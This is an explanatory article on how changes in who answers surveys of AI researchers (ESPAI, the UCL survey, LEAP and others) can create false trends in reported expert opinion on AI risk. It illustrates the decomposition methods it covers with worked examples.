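# How changes in who answers distort the record of expert opinion on AI risk

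## Who has been asked about AI risk since 2016, and why does it matter who answers?

Since 2016, several research groups have asked AI researchers when machines might outperform people at every kind of work, how good or bad the results would be, and how serious a problem it is that a powerful system might do exactly what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. The last question concerns alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. The surveys now span about a decade, and people compare them to infer trends, such as whether experts disagree more or less about alignment difficulty than they did a few years ago.

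Claims about whether AI researchers' views are converging can help a government decide how tightly to regulate AI developers. If researchers who started far apart were converging on the view that alignment is hard, it would look as though evidence had moved them, and the case for caution would get stronger. Convergence on the opposite view would weaken that case. A split that lasts for years suggests that the evidence so far leaves the question open, which makes it sensible to prefer policies that do not depend on either camp being right. None of this requires AI researchers to be good forecasters. The best-known series of surveys of these researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the main report on its 2022 and 2023 rounds, describes the respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting",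 and treats their predictions as one piece of evidence among several.

All of those inferences assume that people changed their minds, but a difference between two surveys is weak evidence of that. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In October 2023, only 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The gap of at least 15 points may reflect a real change of opinion, since a great deal happened in AI in the three years between the surveys. But the questions were worded differently, and the percentages don't show whether both surveys reached the same sort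 of researcher.

Surveys taken within a year of each other can also leave opposite impressions. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote an article about that survey titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered "our survey suggests not".

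The two teams asked different questions, which probably accounts for some of the gap. To isolate the effect of who answers, researchers need to ask several groups the same question. Karger and colleagues did this in 2022, asking how likely AI is to drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 3% among experts on AI, and 4.75% among 15 general experts on existential risk. The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest. The group of existential risk experts was small, and the 95% confidence interval for its median runs from 1.9% to 14%, but even the bottom of that range is far above the superforecasters' median.

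### What the survey terms mean

No complete list of AI researchers exists, so a survey organiser has to work from a partial one. The list from which invitees are drawn is called the sampling frame. For the 2023 ESPAI, it was everyone who had published in the previous year at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR) and whose email address AI Impacts could find. An engineer who trains large models at an AI company but publishes nothing falls outside that frame, however expert. If such people think differently from conference authors, the survey has a coverage error, an error caused by leaving part of the population of interest out of the frame.

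The response rate is the share of people successfully contacted who answer. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 that worked. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, or 15%. The rate is nearer 13% as a share of the roughly 21,800 names the team started with.

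The response rate also depends on what counts as a response. The published rate fell slightly, from 17% for the 2022 ESPAI to 15% for 2023. But only 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 finished the questionnaire, compared with 2,650 of 2,778 in 2023. If only finished questionnaires count, the rate rose from about 12% in 2022 to about 14% in 2023.

A survey's respondent pool is the people whose answers it reports. A low response rate does not by itself make that pool unrepresentative, since the 15% who answered could hold the same spread of views as the 85% who did not. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people's willingness to answer is related to their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was invited to take the 2023 survey, read the questions and declined. A single refusal has little effect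 on the results, but several thousand from people with similar views would change them a lot.

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning AI Impacts surveys a newly drawn group each time, whereas a panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of 339 experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track the beliefs of computer scientists, economists and technologists alongside those of the general public. An analyst can see one person's estimate go from 10% to 30% in a panel, but not in a repeated cross-section. However, panel members drop out (attrition), and a group recruited in 2025 resembles the field less and less as newcomers enter it.

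A composition effect is the part of a change in survey results that comes from a change in who answered. For example, ESPAI's central forecast is for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In all three published rounds, respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America, and in 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. If the share of Asian-educated respondents rises from one round to the next, the average forecast date moves earlier even if nobody has revised a forecast.

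Disagreement among experts means dispersion, or how far their answers lie from one another. Analysts measure it with statistics such as the standard deviation or the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers. People easily confuse dispersion with statistical precision. On Grace and colleagues' chart of HLMI forecasts, the shaded band around each year's average is a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey estimates that average. The band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022, which readers could mistake for convergence among the experts. Quadrupling a sample shrinks such an interval by about half, even if the experts disagree as much as before. The 2023 sample was nearly four times the size of the 2022 one, and the caption attributes the narrower band to that.

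### The main surveys compared

The surveys that people compare differ in most of these respects. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to authors from the same two conferences that ESPAI used at the time. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Field's 2025 survey of AI experts is much smaller. Figures with an asterisk are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of answers by the response rate.

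| Survey | When | Organiser | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | AI Impacts, with others | 2015 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | AI Impacts | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | about 4,300* | 738 | 17% |
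| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Michael and colleagues | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 6,323 (target population) | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | AI Impacts | 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | UCL | AI researchers whom the team selected | roughly 100,000* | 4,260 | 4% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | AI Impacts | Unpublished | tens of thousands | Unpublished | Unpublished |
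| Field | Published 2025 | Field | AI experts | about 1,100* | 111 | about 10% |
| LEAP | Monthly since 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | Standing panel of experts | No comparable figure | 339 members | No comparable figure |

Response rates of 15% or 20% are ordinary for this kind of work. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for invitation lists above 20,000. The 2023 ESPAI did rather well by that standard, and a fall from 21% to 15% is unsurprising for a list that grew elevenfold. However, Hamilton's figures are old, and a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased.

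The UCL survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, is the hardest to assess. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and contrasts its 15% response rate with the UCL survey's 4%. Grace adds that the UCL team selected its survey population in a way that outsiders cannot check, reported no effort to measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded a fifth of completed questionnaires. Grace is judging a rival survey, but a 4% response rate does leave a lot of room for self-selection.

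The UCL survey's invitation list of roughly 100,000 must reach far beyond the 21,800 or so people who published at ESPAI's six venues in a year. The survey may therefore suffer less from coverage error but more from non-response bias, and we can't tell from its size or response rate which survey came closer to the views of the whole field. Timing also matters. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the UCL team collected its responses before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

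Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same sampling frame as the early ESPAI rounds, but their result differed. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in the 2016 ESPAI, 2% in Zhang and colleagues' survey and 5% again in the 2022 ESPAI. A reader would have concluded that worry was fading from the first two figures alone, or that it had more than doubled from the last two. Researchers' worry may have fallen and then risen, but it seems at least as likely that the dip reflects who happened to answer, or the other questions around this one. People also tend to give round numbers such as 1%, 2% or 5%, so a modest change in the pool of respondents can move the median from one to the next.

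### A new invitation list every time

Most claims about trends rely on ESPAI, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016. AI Impacts lists this as one of the survey's strengths and says that it can therefore "accurately report changes over time". Keeping the questions the same removes one source of false trends, but it doesn't control who receives the survey.

AI Impacts rebuilds its list for each round from the previous year's papers. A researcher who published at NeurIPS in 2021 but spent 2022 building a product drops off the list, and a doctoral student whose first paper came out in 2022 joins it. Some people appear in more than one round, but only because they happened to publish in both qualifying years. AI Impacts has published a reanalysis of the 2023 round with open-source code, so outsiders can recompute its results. However, the published answers are anonymous,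 so outsiders have no evident way to follow one person from round to round.

The pool of researchers invited also changed. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to only half of the eligible authors, because it shared the addresses it had collected with another survey. In 2023 it wrote to all eligible authors and added four venues. Two of these, AAAI and IJCAI, cover a wider range of AI topics than the machine learning conferences do. The number of invitations rose more than fourfold in a year, mostly because of these design changes rather than growth in the field.

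Grace and colleagues checked whether adding venues had altered the results. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. This is good evidence that the added venues did not cause the most striking change between the rounds, the move from 2060 to 2047 in the date respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI. The check cannot show that the NeurIPS and ICML researchers who answered in 2023 resembled those who answered in 2022. Still, the largest gap the team reports between groups on this question is the regional gap of 11 years, so even replacing one group entirely with the other would not explain the full 13-year shift. For this forecast and these two years, the simplest explanation is that researchers changed their minds.

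The answers about risk are less reliable. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. All participants were supposed to receive this question, but only 559 of 738 respondents (about three quarters) answered it in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 (nearly all) in 2023. If the quarter who had dropped out by that point in 2022 were less worried than those who stayed, some of the apparent fall in worry comes from more people finishing the questionnaire in 2023. Comparisons with 2016 are weaker still, because that survey had only 352 respondents and there were seven years of turnover among authors between 2016 and 2023.

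AI Impacts ran a fourth round of ESPAI in 2024, but the results had not appeared by early December 2026. Grace wrote on 30 July 2025 that they "should be out soon", in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace*, and the FAQ of 31 October 2025 still listed them as coming soon. The newest published ESPAI answers therefore date from October 2023, and anyone extending the series to the present has to join it to a survey with a different sampling frame.

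## How can disagreement seem to grow or shrink when nobody changes their mind?

A change in who answers can change the average a lot. In an invented example, an organiser asks the four members of a research group how likely AI is to lead to an extremely bad outcome, then asks the group again a few years later, after one member has left and two have joined.

| Researcher | First survey | Second survey |
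|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% |
| C | 15% | 25% |
| D | 50% | has left |
| E | not yet a member | 5% |
| F | not yet a member | 5% |
| Average | 20% | 11% |

The average fell because the most worried member left and two unworried people arrived. Nobody lowered an estimate, and two of the three people who answered twice raised theirs, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the group had become much less worried.

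Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, give an exact formula for splitting such a change between the people who were there both times (stayers), those who arrived in between (joiners) and those who left (leavers). They adapted it from the Price equation in evolutionary biology to study novelists. In words:

(new headcount ÷ old headcount) × change in average = i × (joiners' average − old average) − e × (leavers' average − old average) + r × (stayers' average change)

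Here i, e and r are the numbers of joiners, leavers and stayers, each divided by the old headcount. In the example, i is 2/4, e is 1/4 and r is 3/4, so the right-hand side is −7.5 − 7.5 + 3.75, or −11.25. The group grew from four to five, so dividing by 5/4 gives the 9-point fall. The joiners lowered the average by 6 points, D's departure lowered it by another 6, and the stayers raised it by 3.

The total is exact, but how much of it is assigned to each source depends on the baseline. Sobchuk and Beheim compare joiners and leavers with the old average of the whole group. An analyst could instead compare joiners with the stayers' new answers, and leavers with the stayers' old ones. On the same data, the joiners would then account for −4 points, D's departure for −10 and the stayers for +5. This second method seems better suited to questions about persuasion, since the stayers' figure is the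 average change in their answers.

Economists face the same choice when they ask whether an industry became more productive because its firms improved or because weak firms closed. Melitz and Polanec, in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, studied Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000 and found that the way other methods treat firms entering and leaving the industry introduced a bias of up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years.

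### Comparing groups when nobody can follow individuals

Outsiders can't sort ESPAI's anonymous respondents into stayers, joiners and leavers, but they can still compare groups. In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to explain why two populations have different death rates when, for instance, one of them is also older. The Kitagawa decomposition splits the difference into a part that comes from the mix of groups and a part that comes from different rates within the groups. Applied to the average opinion in two surveys, the two parts are:

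composition part = sum over groups of (change in the group's share × average of its two means)

opinion part = sum over groups of (change in the group's mean × average of its two shares)

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that an analyst needs only each group's share and rate for this, not individual records. That makes it practical for surveys whose organisers withhold individual answers to protect respondents. Economists also have a more general version based on regression, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973, unaware of Kitagawa's work. It can handle traits that don't fall into categories, such as years of experience.

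When a pool has only two groups and their views stay fixed, a change in who answers moves the average forecast by the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups. For example, HLMI forecasts from Asian-educated respondents and the rest differed by 11 years. If the Asian-educated share had risen by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, that would have accounted for roughly 2 years of the 13-year shift in the average forecast.

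A large gap between groups therefore does not show that composition caused a trend, because the groups' shares of respondents must also change. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes this point about poverty. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet changes in the racial mix may explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, if industry researchers differ sharply from academics but make up the same share of respondents in both rounds of a survey, their presence cannot explain a change between the rounds.

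The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh adapted Kitagawa's method to study change over time, using birth cohorts as the groups. He treated change within cohorts as a measure of individual change, and change between cohorts as a measure of the effect of younger people replacing older ones. In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh (1992) complains that people usually forget that public opinion can change "because publics change", and not only because individuals change their minds. He applied the method to American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988, using the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey that questions a new sample of US adults each time. Individual change and cohort replacement both moved the country away from traditional attitudes. Replacement contributed steadily, while the contribution of individual change was erratic from one survey to the next.

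Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, works through a similar case in which the figures are easy to check. Support among Americans for laws against interracial marriage fell from 37% in the early 1970s to 16% in the early 1990s. Adding up Keskintürk's results for each five-year step, changes in the mix of cohorts account for about 11 of those 20 points and changes within cohorts for about 9. But the balance varied a lot. In the step from the early to the late 1970s, within-cohort change took off 2.4 points and composition 1.8. In the next step the figures were 0.5 and 4.5. (A small third term covers cases where a group changes its size and its opinion together.)

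The opinion part is a remainder, so it includes every change within the groups, even those caused by how the organisers ran the survey. Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change in Nonresponse Bias*, used Firebaugh's method to study why the age mix of respondents to the German and US general social surveys strayed further from official population figures in some years than in others. Some of the sharpest changes in Germany coincided with a switch of sampling method. The mismatch fell in 1994, when the organisers began drawing names from population registers. It rose in 1998, when they went back for one round to an older method in which interviewers found households by following a route, and fell in 2000, when they returned to the registers. Nearly all of this appeared in the calculation as change within cohorts. An analyst who applied the same method to ESPAI could mistake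 the effect of a new invitation procedure for a change of opinion.

Gummer adds that the two parts can cancel out, so a flat trend may hide two large movements. The method also cannot separate the effects of ageing from the effects of events. If researchers who began publishing in 2015 have become calmer about AI by 2025, they may have responded to evidence, or people may just grow calmer as they become senior.

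Keskintürk also lists the conditions for the split to be valid. Within each group, willingness to answer must be unrelated to opinion. The boundaries between groups must be stable and not depend on the opinion in question. Birth cohorts meet the second condition because nobody can change their year of birth, but research specialisms may not. Suppose a computer vision researcher becomes worried about AI and moves into safety research. An analyst who groups people by specialism will see one fewer vision researcher and one more safety researcher, and will count a change of mind as a change in composition. The country of someone's first degree, or the year of their first paper, is a safer basis for the groups.

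### What a changing mix does to disagreement

So far the examples have concerned averages, but claims that experts are converging or polarising are about dispersion. A change in the mix affects dispersion too. For any population made up of groups, the variance (the square of the standard deviation, or SD) is:

total variance = sum of w(g)s(g)² + sum of w(g)(m(g) − m)²

where w(g), m(g) and s(g) are each group's share, mean and standard deviation, and m is the overall mean. The first sum measures disagreement inside the groups, and the second measures how far the groups stand from one another. Every term contains a share, so the total can change while every mean and every standard deviation inside the groups stays put.

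Suppose a field has two groups. Members of group A put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 8% on average, with an SD of 12 points. Members of group B are more worried and disagree more among themselves, with a mean of 35% and an SD of 25 points. The table shows what happens when B's share changes, when the groups' means change, and when both happen together, with the SD within each group held constant.

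| Situation | B's share | Mean of A | Mean of B | Overall mean | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Overall SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 8 | 35 | 13.4 | 240.2 | 116.6 | 18.9 |
| B shrinks | 10% | 8 | 35 | 10.7 | 192.1 | 65.6 | 16.1 |
| The means move closer | 20% | 10 | 30 | 14.0 | 240.2 | 64.0 | 17.4 |
| The means move closer and B grows | 50% | 10 | 30 | 20.0 | 384.5 | 100.0 | 22.0 |

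When B shrinks from 20% to 10% of the field, the overall mean drops from 13.4 to 10.7 and the SD from 18.9 to 16.1. A journalist could fairly report that the experts' answers had become less pessimistic and closer together, even though no expert had changed their mind. About half of the fall in variance comes from having fewer people whose answers are far from the rest, and the other half from having fewer members of a group that disagrees a lot internally.

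The last row is the opposite case. The gap between the groups' means narrows from 27 points to 20, which is real convergence and would have lowered the SD to 17.4 if the shares had stayed the same. But B has grown to half the field, and the SD rises to 22.0. Analysts can recover the convergence by standardising, or recalculating the later survey's results with the earlier survey's shares. They can also separate the effects of composition and opinion on the variance by averaging over the two orders in which the shares and the means could have changed, as Kitagawa did for differences in rates. By this method, composition adds 195 to the total variance and the change in the groups' opinions subtracts 67, giving a net rise of 128.

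With the starting means, the SD keeps rising as B's share grows, until B makes up about 83% of the field. As worried people joined, the field would therefore look more and more divided until they were a large majority. Someone who saw the SD rise might think the evidence was making experts disagree more, when the field could equally be partway through a change of personnel that ends in near agreement.

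The same arithmetic limits how much a change in who answers can explain. ESPAI's mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell by 5 points between 2022 and 2023. If the field consisted of groups A and B, with a 27-point gap between them, B's share of respondents would have had to drop by about 19 percentage points to produce that fall on its own, which is a lot for 16 months or less. If the gap were 60 points, a drop of about 8 percentage points would be enough, and the change in who finished the questionnaire might account for that.

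### Which measures can a small minority move?

The standard deviation squares each person's distance from the mean, so a few people far from the rest have a large influence on it. Other measures behave differently. For example, a group of 100 researchers might include 30 who answer 1%, 30 who answer 5%, 30 who answer 10% and a worried group of 10 who answer 80%. The table shows how four common measures change as this worried group changes in size or opinion.

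| Situation | SD | Interquartile range | Share answering 50% or more | Gap between the worried group's mean and everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.7 | 9 | 10% | 75 |
| Five of the worried leave | 17.1 | 9 | 5% | 75 |
| All ten of the worried stay but lower their answers to 40% | 11.0 | 9 | 0% | 35 |
| Thirty more people who answer 80% join | 34.6 | 75 | 31% | 75 |

When five of the ten worried experts drop out of a field of 100, the SD falls by a quarter. The interquartile range does not change, because the worried group lies entirely outside the middle half of the answers. Small changes in who responds therefore have little effect on it, but it also hides real convergence. If the worried ten halve their estimates, it stays at 9 points. But once the worried make up more than a quarter of respondents, the top of the middle half jumps from 10% to 80%, and the interquartile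 range rises from 9 points to 75.

The share of people in the tails, here those who answer 50% or more, is the easiest figure to understand, and a small minority can change it directly. But it depends on the cut-off. When the worried ten go from 80% to 40%, the share answering at least 50% falls from 10% to zero, while the share answering at least 10% stays at 40%. Because people favour round numbers, small revisions can move many answers across a cut-off at once.

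The gap between groups is the only one of the four measures that doesn't depend on how large the groups are, so it is the most useful for judging whether the camps are moving towards each other. But the estimate will be noisy if the minority is small, and the groups need to be defined by something other than their answers. If "the worried" means whoever answers 50% or more, people who stop worrying drop out of the group, and the gap may stay wide however many leave.

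Comparing several measures can show which part of the distribution changed. The median estimate in the 2022 ESPAI was 5%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave 5% or more, so the median was still at least 5%, even though the mean fell by 5 points. The typical respondent was about as worried as before, so the fall must have come mainly from the upper half of the answers, either because fewer very worried people responded or because the same sort of people gave lower estimates. A small change in who responds can alter that part of the distribution most easily.

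### Do populations change their minds or their members?

Turnover often matters a great deal in surveys of the general public. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, examined 178 GSS questions from 1975 to 2008 and inferred that cohort replacement was by far the strongest driver of change. Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) reached a similar view after comparing the effects of birth cohort and survey year on a range of GSS opinion questions. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, summarise that finding as evidence that change across the population most likely takes the form of cohort replacement.

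Panels allow a more direct test, because researchers can see whether a person's change of answer lasts. If people update their views, their third answer should resemble their second more than their first. If their answers only vary around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) compared the two accounts on 183 questions, most of which the GSS had put to three separate panels, giving 536 tests. Settled views fitted better in 71% of the tests and updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel, and they concerned reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars rather than opinions.

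This evidence is limited because each panel covered about four years, and the method can detect lasting change but not how many people changed. Vaisey and Kiley also acknowledge that major public events can permanently change opinions. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running panels and points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the dispute to researchers testing whether people change instead of measuring how much.

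The 71% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI researchers. Many GSS questions are about topics such as gender, religion and civil liberties, on which people often settle their views when young. Few AI researchers grew up with a settled view on the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, and the field's researchers have seen a lot of new evidence in a short time. Studies of how scientists adopt new ideas are a closer comparison, though they cover scientific theories and research output rather than forecasts.

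The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. The evidence for this idea, now known as Planck's principle, is mixed. Sobchuk and Beheim describe a study of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. The theory won wide acceptance without needing generational turnover, and older scientists were keener to adopt it than younger ones, arguably because their jobs were more secure. But when Sobchuk and Beheim applied their own method to the topics of more than 23,000 works of fiction from 1850 to 1940, turnover among authors was a stronger force than change within careers. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) got a more even result for fiction from 1880 to 1999. Of the variance that time explained, 54.7% was better explained by an author's year of birth than by the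 year of publication.

The most detailed evidence from science comes from research areas that lost a leading figure. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total hardly changed. People from outside the subfield wrote most of the additional papers. They drew on newer ideas from other areas, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

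These subfields changed direction largely because the people working in them changed. The newcomers did not publish more overall, so they had apparently shifted effort from other topics. Azoulay and colleagues also found signs that the prospect of challenging a star had kept outsiders away. If something similar happens in AI, who joins a research area depends partly on who already dominates it, and joiners and leavers are less independent than the decompositions make them look. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants and did not survey opinions. They also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure and leave open whether the results hold for industrial research, which is a serious limit here because companies do much of the work on advanced AI.

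This evidence doesn't give a reliable default for whether a shift in opinion among AI researchers comes from people changing their minds or from changes in who works in the field. The plate tectonics case shows that scientists can change their minds within a generation, but the work on deaths in the life sciences shows that turnover can redirect a field within a few years.

### When is a change in the pool an error?

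Whether a composition effect counts as an error depends on what the survey is meant to find out. Suppose a government wants to know whether evidence about AI systems has been persuading researchers that alignment is hard. It needs to know how the views of people who saw the evidence changed, excluding any shift caused by joiners and leavers. In the first invented example, the relevant figure is the stayers' average rise of 5 points, and the 9-point fall in the group's average would mislead.

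If the same government instead wants to know what AI researchers currently believe, perhaps because it is choosing advisers or expects those beliefs to shape how companies build AI, the composition effect is part of the answer. If half of the worried researchers have really left the field, the remaining researchers are less worried on average, and their answers are closer together. Removing the effect would describe the field as it was before they left. The subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied did move in new directions, whether or not any of the original members accepted the newcomers' ideas.

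When the respondent pool changes without a matching change in the field, the resulting shift in the figures is an error on either question. In the example with groups A and B, suppose half of group B leaves research and nobody replaces them. B's share falls from 20% to about 11%, the mean from 13.4 to 11.0 and the SD from 18.9 to 16.4. The figures are the same if half of group B ignores the invitation, or if the organisers switch to a list that misses that half. A reader can't tell from the two sets of answers which of these happened. In 2023, for example, AI Impacts added four venues to ESPAI's list without any corresponding change in who was doing AI research.

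The two questions also call for different corrections. To measure persuasion, analysts can hold the groups' shares fixed, which removes the effects of both real turnover and accidents of sampling if they have chosen the right groups. This is a reasonable approximation, but it leaves out some people who enter AI research because evidence about its dangers has already persuaded them. To measure what the field believes, analysts should instead weight each survey to match the field as it stood that year, which requires knowing who was in it.

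## How has the AI research population changed, and do newcomers think differently?

AI research has grown roughly tenfold since the first ESPAI round. By the conferences' own counts, NeurIPS received about 1,800 submissions in 2015 and more than 21,000 in 2025. ICML submissions rose from about 1,000 to about 12,000 over the same decade, and ICLR submissions rose from about 500 in 2017 to more than 19,000 for its 2026 meeting. These figures exaggerate the growth in the number of researchers, because researchers often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference and many co-author several papers a year.

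AI Impacts' invitation lists are closer to a headcount. The 2016 list had 1,634 names. The 2022 list had about 4,300 but covered only half of the eligible authors, so a full list for the same two conferences would have had about 8,700, a fivefold increase in six years. Even if every 2015 author had still been publishing in 2021, they would have made up less than a fifth of that year's authors. Comparing the 2016 and 2022 rounds therefore mostly means comparing earlier researchers with those who came after them.

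Expected timing for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, with the date for a 50% chance moving from 2061 to 2060. Views on AI safety changed more. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%. Changes of mind among the 2015 authors can't explain all of that rise. Even if every one of them had still been publishing and had come to hold this view, about 60% of the newcomers would have had to share it for the total to reach 68%. Chance could explain some of the gap, since only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. But a good part of the rise probably came from newcomers who disagreed with the people they joined or replaced. The surveys can't show whether the newcomers already held that view or formed it after they arrived.

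The 2023 survey allows a more direct comparison between newer and longer-serving researchers. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 54.4% of those with five or more years in their field, 51.4% of those with ten or more and 48.0% of those with twenty or more. The median respondent had spent about five years in their area, so the figure for people with less experience must be around 61%. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect on answers to this question, which seems right for tracking trends. If the share of people with under five years' experience rose by 20 percentage points, the 7-point gap between them and more experienced researchers would add only 1.4 points to the overall figure. An influx of newcomers would also raise worry, so it is a poor explanation for the fall in worry between 2022 and 2023.

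Full-time AI safety researchers are still a small part of this population. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were about 1,100 of them, up from about 400 in 2022, with about 600 doing technical work. If all 600 had been on ESPAI's 2023 list of 18,459 working addresses, had answered at the same rate as everyone else, and had put the risk 30 points higher on average, they would have raised the mean by about 1 point. In a survey of a hundred people recruited through safety researchers' contacts, people from this group could decide the result.

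### Who is missing from a list of authors?

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (*Science*, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. This figure excludes unpublished work, and many researchers and engineers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, publish little or nothing, so they may never enter the sampling frame.

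How much this distorts an average depends on how many people the list misses and how different they are:

coverage error in the mean = share of the field missed × (mean of those on the list − mean of those missed)

A survey's average is unaffected by gaps in its list if no researchers are missing, or if those missing would give the same average answer as those listed. A constant error doesn't affect the trend, because it cancels out when one year's result is subtracted from another's. An error that grows with the missing share does. Suppose that in two surveys, the researchers on the list put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 9% on average, while those missing from it put the risk at 19%. If the missing group grows from 10% to 30% of the field, the field's true average rises from 10% to 12%, but the survey shows 9% both times. The organisers would miss this change even if they sent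 the same question to the same kind of list each time.

The missing share could easily keep growing. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, the people who see the strongest systems first will often be unable to write about them. Whether this matters for surveys of opinion depends on how much those people's views differ from everyone else's, which is the second factor in the formula.

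### Does opinion go with employer?

The interviews are the most detailed evidence that it does. Field and colleagues asked whether AI would automate AI research, and whether this would set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one until the process no longer needs people. Seven interviewees worked at frontier labs, which the team defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked at other companies and two worked at nonprofits.

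Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path from current systems to automated AI research. The academics were more divided and more sceptical of explosive growth, and several thought the field would need conceptual breakthroughs first. But only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least four of the nine academics must have been among those 20. A researcher can therefore doubt that explosive growth is coming and still regard the attempt to automate AI research as dangerous. A survey that covered only one of these views would misrepresent how far apart the two groups are.

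This sample can't be used to estimate percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They had found ten of the 25 through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, and most of the rest through papers or workshops on closely related topics. Field coded the interview themes without a second person to check the judgements, and the team used an AI model, Claude, to sort interviewees into the categories behind its charts. The team also sought out contrary views, which helps show the range of opinion but makes the sample even less random.

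The interviewees gave several reasons for the divide. Lab researchers said they had watched systems improve first-hand and had seen earlier objections fail. They also said that their managers encouraged discussion of recursive improvement, whereas an academic who raised it risked looking like a crank. Sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some lab researchers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs.

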